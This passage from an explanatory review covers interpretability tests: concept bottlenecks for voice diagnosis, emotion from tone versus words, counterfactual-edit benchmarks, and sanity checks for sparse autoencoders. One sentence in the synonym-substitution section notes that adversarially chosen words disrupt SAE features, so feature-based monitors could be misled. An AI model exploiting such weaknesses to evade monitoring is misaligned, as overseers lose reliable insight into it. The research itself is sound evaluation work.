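In a medical example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the score for tumour grade also encodes whether the cancer has spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade. The researchers conclude that concept embeddings may be unsuitable for high-risk uses.

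*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so they can't fully explain a model's answers even without leakage. A model may need some leakage to be accurate and still improve when people correct it. The argument is weaker for the voice detector, where embeddings were no more accurate than plain scores, probably because the nine concepts and five patient facts already cover most of what the task needs.

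### Why voices are harder to label than photographs

Judging whether a voice is strained or just hoarse takes a trained listener, while almost anyone can see whether a bird has white wings. Patients' recordings are also harder to collect and share than pictures of birds, and a quarter of the patients in the Italian collection had no notes to take labels from.

With so few patients, each wrong label has more influence on the network, and a chance pattern is easier to mistake for a real one. Adding a new concept, such as "monotonous speech", would also take a lot of work, because the doctors' notes would probably not mention it often enough and experts would have to listen to every recording again.

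### Concepts scored by an audio language model

Chen and Hirschberg (2026), in *An Audio Language Model-Based Voice Concept Bottleneck Framework for Interpretable Health Assessment*, try to use one set of expert labels for several health conditions. They fine-tuned the audio language model Audio Flamingo Next on recordings that clinicians had rated for seven properties: overall severity, roughness, breathiness, strain, weakness, abnormal pitch and abnormal loudness. The model scores each property from 1 to 5. Because it follows written instructions, it can also score properties that the clinicians never rated. The researchers had it score a second list of properties about speaking behaviour, including tempo and variation in pitch.

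A small classifier made of decision trees receives the mean and standard deviation of each concept score over a speaker's clips. Unlike the joint loss, this design does not use the diagnoses to train the concept scores, so the audio model cannot learn to encode hidden information about a diagnosis in them.

The researchers tested both lists on depression and on dysarthria, which impairs control of the muscles used for speech. The table shows the percentage of speakers classified correctly. The last column includes only the eight speakers with dysarthria.

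| Input to the classifier | Depression (116 speakers) | Dysarthria (15 speakers) | Severity of dysarthria (8 speakers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice quality scores | 75.8 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Speaking behaviour scores | 86.2 | 73.3 | 37.5 |
| Standard acoustic measurements | 72.5 | 53.3 | 37.5 |
| Voice quality scores from a speech encoder | 63.0 | 80.0 | 62.5 |
| Earlier neural network without a bottleneck | 83.9 | – | – |

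Each list did better on the condition it seems suited to, since depression changes how people speak and dysarthria affects how they produce sound. But the study had very few speakers. For depression, the advantage over the earlier network amounts to about three people. The two lists differ by one person in detecting dysarthria and by three in judging its severity. The study also doesn't compare its results with the same audio model trained to diagnose depression directly, which would show how much the bottleneck reduces performance.

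Before fine-tuning, the audio model's scores had an average correlation of only 0.13 with the clinicians' ratings, and the correlation for roughness was about zero. Fine-tuning raised the average to 0.52, which is still moderate. The best result for depression used the speaking behaviour scores, which have the least evidence that their names are correct because there are no clinicians' ratings to compare them with.

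Chen and Hirschberg used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the classifier's inputs, to see which scores mattered. Slow tempo and little variation in pitch mattered most for depression, which fits psychiatric descriptions of depressed speech as slow and monotonous. But SHAP explains only the decision trees, not whether the score called "slow tempo" measures tempo. The researchers also did not edit or remove any single concept.

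The depression recordings are interviews, so the audio model's input includes what people say as well as how they sound. Someone who talks about feeling hopeless might get a higher score for monotonous speech because of their words. The researchers suspect a similar effect in the untuned model, whose overall severity scores may have depended on how coherent the speech was.

### "I'm fine", in a cheerful or an angry voice

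"I'm fine" means something different in a cheerful voice than in an angry one. If a classifier has only one score for "positive emotion", you can't tell whether a high value comes from the words or the voice. Scoring them separately shows which it is, and also shows when the two conflict. Listeners often need to notice that conflict, for example when someone is being sarcastic or hiding distress.

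Audio language models often judge emotion by the words rather than the voice. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on neutral sentences spoken in emotional voices. Qwen2.5-Omni identified the emotion in 34.0 percent of recordings, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. Adding a transcript of the same words lowered its accuracy to 19.8 percent but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 34.9 to 41.7 percent.

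In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) generated 77,559 synthetic speech clips combining five vocal emotions with positive, neutral and negative sentences. They asked four models to judge the voice and the words separately. When a sad voice said something positive, such as "I am fine", no model got both right more than 2 percent of the time. For angry voices with positive words, the models' accuracy on both ranged from 0 to 44 percent.

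Three people listened to 150 of the clips, and their majority vote matched the intended emotion in only 64.6 percent of cases. Labels for tone of voice are therefore uncertain, even though assigning them requires no medical training.

Fine-tuning the three open models on these clips raised their share of fully correct answers from between 21 and 32 percent to about 68 percent. Before fine-tuning, a linear classifier could identify the emotion of the voice from the last layer of their language models with 59 to 67 percent accuracy, while the models' own answers were right 36 to 43 percent of the time. The models apparently made little use of this information when answering.

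### Recognising emotion from a written description

Zhang and Hain (2026), in *From Speech to Editable Concepts*, separate words from tone by using a language model to classify emotion from a short text instead of the recording. Other software produces the contents of this text. It transcribes the speech, measures its pitch, loudness and rate, and estimates the speaker's age and gender. The text describes the average level and variation of both pitch and loudness in five steps from "very low" to "very high", with thresholds based on the training recordings.

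Pitch, loudness and rate are measurements, so their names have a clear meaning. The speaker's traits are guesses, and their accuracy varies. On CREMA-D, a collection of 7,442 clips in which 91 actors say twelve neutral sentences in different emotions, the guessed gender was right for 96.3 percent of clips, but the guessed ten-year age band was right for only 35.9 percent.

The table compares Qwen2.5-Omni with written concepts and with the recording itself, after fine-tuning for each. The scores are macro-F1 in percent.

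| Collection | Best set of concepts | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (acted, neutral sentences) | 45.6 | 78.7 |
| IEMOCAP (acted conversations) | 75.0 | 82.7 |
| MELD (television dialogue) | 38.5 | 41.1 |

The loss is greatest on CREMA-D, where only the voice expresses the emotion. The recordings evidently contain a lot that the descriptions leave out, perhaps including the roughness and strain that doctors listen for. Fine-tuning may also explain part of the difference, because it adapted the audio encoder too when the model received recordings.

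A predictor with separate inputs may still use them badly. Without fine-tuning, the text model Qwen2.5 scored 27.9 on CREMA-D from pitch, loudness and rate alone. Adding the transcript lowered this to 5.9, because the sentences are neutral and the model usually predicted "neutral". After fine-tuning, the transcript helped, raising the score of Llama 3.1 from 41.9 to 45.1. The sentences carry no emotion, but each may have its own typical pitch and rate, which would help the model detect an unusual reading.

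Zhang and Hain then removed one acoustic concept at a time from the description without retraining the predictor. On CREMA-D, removing speech rate lowered Qwen2.5's score the most, by 6.3 points. Across the three language models tested, this removal changed 48 percent of "neutral" predictions to "disgust", all for clips in the two fastest speech-rate steps. In CREMA-D, 37 percent of neutral clips are in the fastest step, compared with 12 percent of disgusted ones. The predictor had learned to associate fast speech with neutral emotion, which may hold only for these actors and sentences. A classifier that takes the recording itself as input could learn the same shortcut without anyone noticing.

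On MELD, removing a concept never changed Qwen2.5's overall score by more than 0.3 points. But removing the loudness level turned 7 percent of "happy" predictions into "neutral", while other predictions moved the opposite way. A concept can therefore affect many individual answers while barely changing the overall score. Some predictions may also have changed because a line was missing, since the predictor was trained only on complete descriptions.

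### Changing only the pitch

The study removed concepts but never set one to a different value. An invented example shows how such an edit would work. A woman says "I'm fine", and the predictor receives one of two descriptions:

| Concept | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | I'm fine | I'm fine |
| Pitch level | High | Low |
| Loudness level | High | High |
| Speech rate | Fast | Fast |
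| Age and gender | 30s, female | 30s, female |
| Predicted emotion | Happy | Angry |

To follow the arithmetic, imagine a simple predictor with only two possible answers. The positive words add 1.0 to the score for "happy", and the loud voice adds 1.2 to the score for "angry". Each step of pitch above the middle adds 0.5 to "happy" and subtracts 0.5 from "angry", and each step below does the reverse. With high pitch, one step above the middle, the scores are 1.5 and 0.7, so the probability of "happy" is

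$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.5-0.7)}} \approx 0.69$$

With low pitch, the scores are 0.5 and 1.7, and the probability of "angry" is about 0.77.

The pitch description must have caused the label to change, since nothing else changed and the predictor has no other source of information. This is an advantage over a model's written explanation of its own answer, which may not reflect how it reached that answer. But the result may not hold for another predictor or set of descriptions. The same five pitch steps apply to all speakers in a collection, so "low" is unusually deep for a woman but may be ordinary for a man. The same edit could have a different effect, or none, if the description said "male".

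The example is weak evidence about a model that hears the recording. That model might rely on voice quality or the timing of a pause and hardly use average pitch, or it might ignore the voice and go by the words "I'm fine". Even if Qwen2.5-Omni gave the same two labels when reading descriptions and when listening, it could reach them in different ways. To test the listening model, researchers would have to lower the pitch of the recording while keeping the words, loudness and timing the same. They would also need to check that the software hadn't made the voice sound artificial, since the model might respond to that instead. Steering a feature inside the model, as Faisal and colleagues did for emotions, avoids altering the recording, but then researchers need separate evidence that the feature's name is accurate.

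## Testing whether a named concept is what the model uses

Suppose researchers find a feature in a model that rates restaurant reviews, and name it "complaint about service". The name could mislead if the feature responds to complaints of any kind, if it responds to the right reviews but has no effect on the rating, or if it affects the rating only when someone raises it far above its usual value. Researchers have used six main kinds of test on the systems described so far, and none would detect all of these problems.

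The table lists them roughly in order of how much a good result shows about what the model uses.

| Test | What a good result makes unlikely | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The vocabulary leaves out most of the activations | The words are wrong, as when "coffee, bongo, rattle" headed the description of metal poured into a dish |
| Agreement with labels or listeners | The name doesn't fit the examples | The name is too broad, like "a man is speaking" for a feature that responds to "ba" |
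| Detection from the name | The name fits only the examples used to write it | The model makes no use of the feature |
| Ablation | The model does the task equally well without the feature | The feature does more than its name says, as "overpriced" may track general displeasure |
| Steering with a check for side effects | The feature has no effect, or disturbs everything | The model never produces such strong activations on its own |
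| Comparison with edited inputs | The explanation is wrong about how much a concept matters | The concept affects the answer through a different part of the network |

Showing that a model uses a feature requires changing something and measuring the effect on its answer. Ablation and steering do this, unlike reconstruction, agreement and detection tests, but they can put the network in a state that no real input would produce. Editing the input avoids this problem because the model processes the edited text or recording in the ordinary way.

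If ablating a feature has little effect, the feature's name may still be right. HuBERT would still detect the spoken letter "A" without its best feature for that letter, because hundreds of other features carry the same information. Names still need to be checked when ablation does have an effect, because a feature can matter to the rating even if its name is wrong.

### Rewriting one aspect of a review

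Editing inputs also gives a measured effect to check an explanation against. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) builds such a test from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers rewrote each review to make one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or not mentioned, while keeping everything else the same. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled every text, and for 99 percent of the edits the majority label matched the intended change.

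Let N(x) be the model's probabilities for one to five stars on the original review, and N(x′) its probabilities on the edited one. The true effect of the edit is the difference between them. An explanation method E has to predict this difference from the original review, and its error is the distance between the prediction and the true effect:

$$\text{effect} = N(x') - N(x), \qquad \text{error} = \mathrm{dist}\big(\text{effect},\, E(x)\big)$$

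Take the review "The pasta was superb, but we waited fifty minutes and nobody apologised". An edit that improves only the service might read "The pasta was superb, and the staff were quick and friendly". With made-up probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
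| Edited review | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| True effect | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Effect according to the explanation | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The explanation is wrong by 0.10 in four of the five columns, so the ordinary (Euclidean) distance is

$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.2$$

Abraham and colleagues also compare the direction and length of the two effects separately. Here the cosine similarity is 0.94, so the predicted direction is nearly right. The true effect has length 0.37 and the predicted effect has length 0.20, so the explanation underestimates the importance of service by almost half.

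The benchmark can also distinguish how much a concept affects people's ratings from how much it affects a model's. When service changed from negative to positive, the crowdworkers' overall ratings rose by 0.98 stars on average, while those of BERT, a small language model fine-tuned on the reviews, rose by 1.42. For food, the increases were close, at 1.84 and 1.90. An explanation that matched people's views on service would be plausible, but it would underestimate the effect of service on BERT's ratings.

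Abraham and colleagues compared TCAV and several other concept methods with a simple baseline. To predict the effect of better service, the baseline finds another real review that describes good service but matches the original review on the other aspects. The predicted effect is the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. In the main test on BERT, the baseline performed best overall, and only two other methods matched it on any of the distance measures.

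The comparison puts TCAV at a disadvantage. The baseline is given the intended change and predicted labels for all four aspects. TCAV is given neither, so it gives the same score whether an edit changes service from bad to good or removes it from the review. It also measures a rate of change along a direction, not a difference in probabilities. The poor result therefore shows that TCAV scores are bad at predicting what a particular edit will do, which TCAV's inventors did not claim they could predict.

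The baseline has a different limitation. It doesn't use the network's internal activations, so it can predict the effect of better service without identifying where the model represents service. Testing a named feature requires combining the edit with a change to the feature. In the example, the average rating is 3.0 stars for the original review and 3.9 for the edited one. Researchers could run the edited review again while holding "complaint about service" at its value for the original. If the rating drops to 3.2, the feature accounts for 0.7 of the 0.9-star increase. If it stays at 3.9, the information about service reaches the rating by another route. Repeating this with an edit to the food would check for side effects, because fixing the service feature shouldn't change how much the food affects the rating.

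### Generated reviews, CVs and medical complaints

People who rewrite a review may unintentionally change things such as its tone or level of detail. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) therefore treat human edits as only an approximation of the true effect, and generate all the texts from explicit rules about how concepts influence one another. In the job-application texts, for example, gender affects education and work experience, which affect the applicant's quality. GPT-4o writes a personal statement from the concept values, a template and details about an invented author.

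To change one concept, Toker and colleagues set its new value, work out the consequences under the rules and have GPT-4o write the text again. They keep the template and author the same and turn off random sampling so that it can't add other differences. They do this for job applications, descriptions of symptoms, and interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work. The texts average a little over 300 words, much longer than a typical restaurant review.

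Their effects differ in meaning from those in CEBaB, where everything else is supposed to stay constant. If changing an applicant's gender also changes their work experience, the measured effect includes both. A model that ignored gender and used only work experience would still show an effect of gender. Such a measurement is useful for studying a concept's overall consequences, but less so for finding out whether the model uses the concept itself.

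Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. They used an error distance like CEBaB's and an order score, which measures how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the greater effect on a class's probability. A perfect method would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5. The table gives average results for some of the methods.

| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order score (higher is better) |
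|---|---|---|
| Find a similar text, using an encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Find a similar text, using predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Find a similar text, using general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Have a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the activations (symptoms only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

In earlier work on CEBaB, rewriting texts with a language model worked better than searching for similar texts. Toker and colleagues suggest this was because people had written the correct answers, and language models are good at imitating human edits. If so, the way CEBaB was made gave rewriting an advantage. LIBERTy may instead favor searching, because search methods draw their texts from the same generator that produced the correct answers.

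The best method also had a much lower error on DeBERTa (0.16), a small model fine-tuned on these tasks, than on GPT-4o (0.48). The encoder that finds the similar texts was fine-tuned on the same tasks, so it may resemble DeBERTa much more closely than it resembles GPT-4o.

Even the best method could miss an important concept. In the job applications, the three concepts with the largest effect on GPT-4o's answers were work experience, education and race. The method instead listed education, work experience and age. Someone using it to look for discrimination would have missed race, although part of race's effect may have come through other concepts.

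### The same test for sound

CEBaB's approach should work well for audio, because software can change the pitch or speed of a recording without changing the words. Researchers could raise the pitch of someone saying "I'm fine" and measure the change in an emotion classifier's output. An explanation method would have to predict that change from the original recording. Researchers could also use a text-to-speech system to generate the sentence in another voice, though this would also change the accent and rhythm unless the system controls them separately.

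Audio needs a control that written reviews don't, because editing software can leave traces in the sound. When Wang and colleagues passed young speakers' recordings through the codec EnCodec without any steering, the estimated age rose by almost nine years. A benchmark would therefore need a version of each recording that has gone through the same software with its pitch unchanged. Suppose the probability of "happy" is 0.30 for the original, 0.40 for this control and 0.55 for the version with raised pitch. The change in pitch accounts for 0.15 of the increase, and the processing for the other 0.10.

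Some existing recordings could serve as pairs. In CREMA-D, the same actor says the same sentence in different emotions. These pairs can measure the effect of an angry voice, but not of high pitch alone, because an actor who sounds angry also changes loudness, speed and voice quality. Doctors' terms such as "rough" and "strained" would be especially difficult to test, since adding roughness to a recording is much harder than raising its pitch by a few semitones.

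For music, the pitch shifts that Lin and Xia used to link chord features could also test whether the features are named correctly. If a feature represents C major chords, shifting a recording up by a semitone should deactivate it during those chords and activate the feature for C sharp major. A feature that merely responds to loud piano chords would stay active.

### Comparing SAE features with random ones

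CEBaB requires a list of concepts at the start, and an SAE doesn't come with one. Researchers therefore often judge SAEs by more general measures, such as how well the SAE reconstructs activations, but these mean little unless random features score clearly worse.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested reconstruction on artificial data. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 at a time, as a network with superposition might. They then trained four types of SAE to recover the directions, counting a direction as found if the cosine similarity was above 0.8. When all directions were equally common, three of the types explained about two thirds of the variance or slightly more, yet one of these SAEs found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9 percent of them.

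Real features vary greatly in how common they are. When Korznikov and colleagues made their artificial features vary in the same way, all four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) explained 71 percent of the variance. The TopK SAE found 43 percent of the feature directions and the others found only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that make them up, especially rare ones.

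Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and compared them with three restricted versions:

- Random directions: the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values, while the encoder learned freely.
- Random encoder: chance determined which inputs each feature responds to, apart from a threshold that could still change.
- Nearly random directions: the decoder could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

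The SAE with nearly random directions did about as well as the fully trained one. It scored 0.87 on detection, compared with 0.90. When a single feature had to recognise a concept such as a profession or a language, its accuracy was 0.69, compared with 0.72. In a third test, RAVEL, facts are edited by replacing feature values. For example, replacing some values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French. The scores were 0.73 for nearly random directions and 0.72 for the fully trained SAE.

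"Nearly random" makes these results sound worse for SAEs than they are. Suppose r is the random starting direction and f is a meaningful direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The feature

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

satisfies the restriction and still has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. At this layer, Gemma has 2,304 activations, and in such a large space a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given one. The restriction therefore leaves room to learn a great deal. The encoder, which determines when a feature is active, could also learn freely in this version, and a detection score depends only on when the feature is active.

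The stricter versions did worse on most tests. With random directions, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. With a random encoder, only about 30 percent of features had detection scores above 0.7. So trained SAEs do learn something these scores can measure.

Recognising a concept with a single feature was the exception. In one comparison, the SAE with random directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one, and the SAE with a random encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. A feature that matches "laughter" is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has isolated laughter, unless a search through random features finds no match as good.

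Tests can also use a language model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) state their result in the title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A transformer with random weights still passes on which words it has received, so an SAE could find a feature for the word "refund" in it. The name "refund" would be correct, but it would not show what a trained model has learned. Comparing audio features with those of an untrained network could be even more informative, because loudness and pitch are already present in the sound.

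### How reliable the benchmark scores are

Researchers often compare SAEs using *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests that includes detection, recognising concepts with a few features, and editing facts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked whether six SAEBench scores are stable and whether they rise as an SAE improves.

The two tests based on ablation did badly. One takes a classifier trained to recognise a profession from misleading examples, such as a set in which all doctors are men. Removing the features for gender should make the classifier rely less on gender. The other removes the features for one profession and checks that this harms a classifier for that profession more than classifiers for others. When Chanin removed 500 features at a time, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean that training made the SAEs worse. Even when only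 10 features were removed, a perfect SAE built from the true features of artificial data scored lower on the gender test than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

The scores can also vary too much for a single comparison. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of these scores, two single runs have to differ by about

$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

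before the difference is significant at the 5 percent level. For the test with several professions, removing 50 features gave an average score of 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. A reliable difference would have to be at least 0.083, almost as large as the score.

Chanin's criticism applies to these two tests, not to ablation in general. Both tests measure the effect of ablation on a separate classifier, whereas Chanin and colleagues' earlier ablations of first-letter features measured the effect on the model's own answers.

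The most reliable score measured concept recognition across 113 datasets instead of the original 5. A difference of only 0.004 to 0.008 in this score was enough to distinguish two SAEs, though it was still difficult to separate SAEs of the same type. On artificial data, SAEs that had found more accurate directions mostly scored better on a similar test. On several other scores, the best design was different in each of three training runs with different random seeds.

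Detection is the most common test of feature names, and its scores were stable when Chanin repeated it. But Chanin couldn't check the scores' accuracy against known features, because artificial activations have no text for a labeller to read.

### Plain classifiers and the case for SAEs

If SAE features match the concepts a model represents, classifiers built on those features should be good at recognising the concepts. Chanin reports that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that classifiers using a few SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression on the activations. This was also true when examples were scarce, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data, conditions in which a small set of meaningful features might have been expected to help. Chanin adds that researchers at Google DeepMind found much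 the same on a safety task, and that in another comparison, steering a model with SAE features worked less well than prompting it.

This is a strong reason to use a plain classifier if you already know the concept and have labelled examples. The classifier takes less compute, and its name comes from the labels. But like any probe, it doesn't show that the model uses the information the classifier detects, so it needs the same ablation and editing tests as an SAE feature.

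Defenders of SAEs can reply that a classifier can't find a concept nobody has thought of. For example, few people would have collected labelled examples in advance of the double colons that gave away AI-written peer reviews. Once researchers have got the idea for a concept from an SAE, they can train a plain classifier to detect it more accurately. But if SAEs are mainly a source of ideas, their feature names are hypotheses, and each one needs testing before anyone relies on it.

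The steering results also depend on which features researchers choose. Arad and colleagues improved steering two- to threefold by selecting features that affect the output, so some of the earlier failures may have come from poor selection. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. They recommend their restricted SAEs as a minimum standard for new designs.

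### When one word changes

CEBaB's edits are meant to change a concept, but edits meant to leave the concepts unchanged are just as useful, because a feature that changes anyway may have the wrong name. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 50 versions of each text by replacing one word with a synonym. They then compared the most active features at the end of the original and altered texts.

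Across five SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3, only 66 to 73 percent of these features stayed the same on average after a single word was changed. But when Li and colleagues followed the few most active features individually, none switched off. A short description based on the strongest features is therefore probably much more stable than a complete list.

Some change is also reasonable, because the texts were at most about 30 tokens long, so one word is a noticeable part of each, and few synonyms mean exactly the same thing. Replacing "waiter" with "server" could rightly switch off a feature for the word "waiter", but it shouldn't switch off one for "complaint about service". A test of names would have to separate these two kinds of feature, and Li and colleagues' averages don't.

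They also searched for the replacement words that disrupt the features most, and these had much larger effects. Feature names may therefore be unreliable for monitoring a model when someone wants to mislead the monitor.

### Doubts that began with images

Image researchers raised many of these doubts years before SAEs became a common tool for interpreting language models. In 2017, Bau and colleagues compared a network's units with randomly rotated ones, and Kim and colleagues tested each concept against random sets of photos. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) cites two further examples from 2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. The comparisons with random features and the tests with small input changes continue this older work. The doubts about using language models as labellers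 and judges are newer, although they now apply to images too.

Chiaburu and colleagues tested 27 combinations of SAE, image encoder and dataset. They divided each image into a four-by-four grid and had a captioning model describe each square. A language model named each feature from these captions, then used the name to predict how active the feature would be in other squares. As in Bills and colleagues' work on GPT-2, the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

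All 27 SAEs reconstructed the image embeddings well, explaining between 89 and 99 percent of the variance, but their average name scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Two other measures intended to capture interpretability, one based on these names and one on how similar a feature's images are, did not correlate strongly with each other or with reconstruction. Choosing an SAE by one of these measures could therefore mean rejecting the SAE that scores best on another.

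Many of these SAEs were hardly sparse, however, so low scores for their names are not surprising. The sparsest type, with under 1 percent of its features active at a time, had the highest average name score, 0.35. But sparsity alone doesn't explain the differences, because a type with half its features active averaged 0.26, while one with a fifth active averaged only 0.08.

A small survey of 16 participants gives the name scores some support. For two features, "branches" and "water", the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the participants' scores (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions in one set-up, the score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe. But the captioning model was told to describe only textures, shapes and colours, and most of the resulting names were rather generic.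 As with the audio captioner that missed the syllable "ba", a low score may reflect what the captions leave out, even if the feature has a clear meaning.
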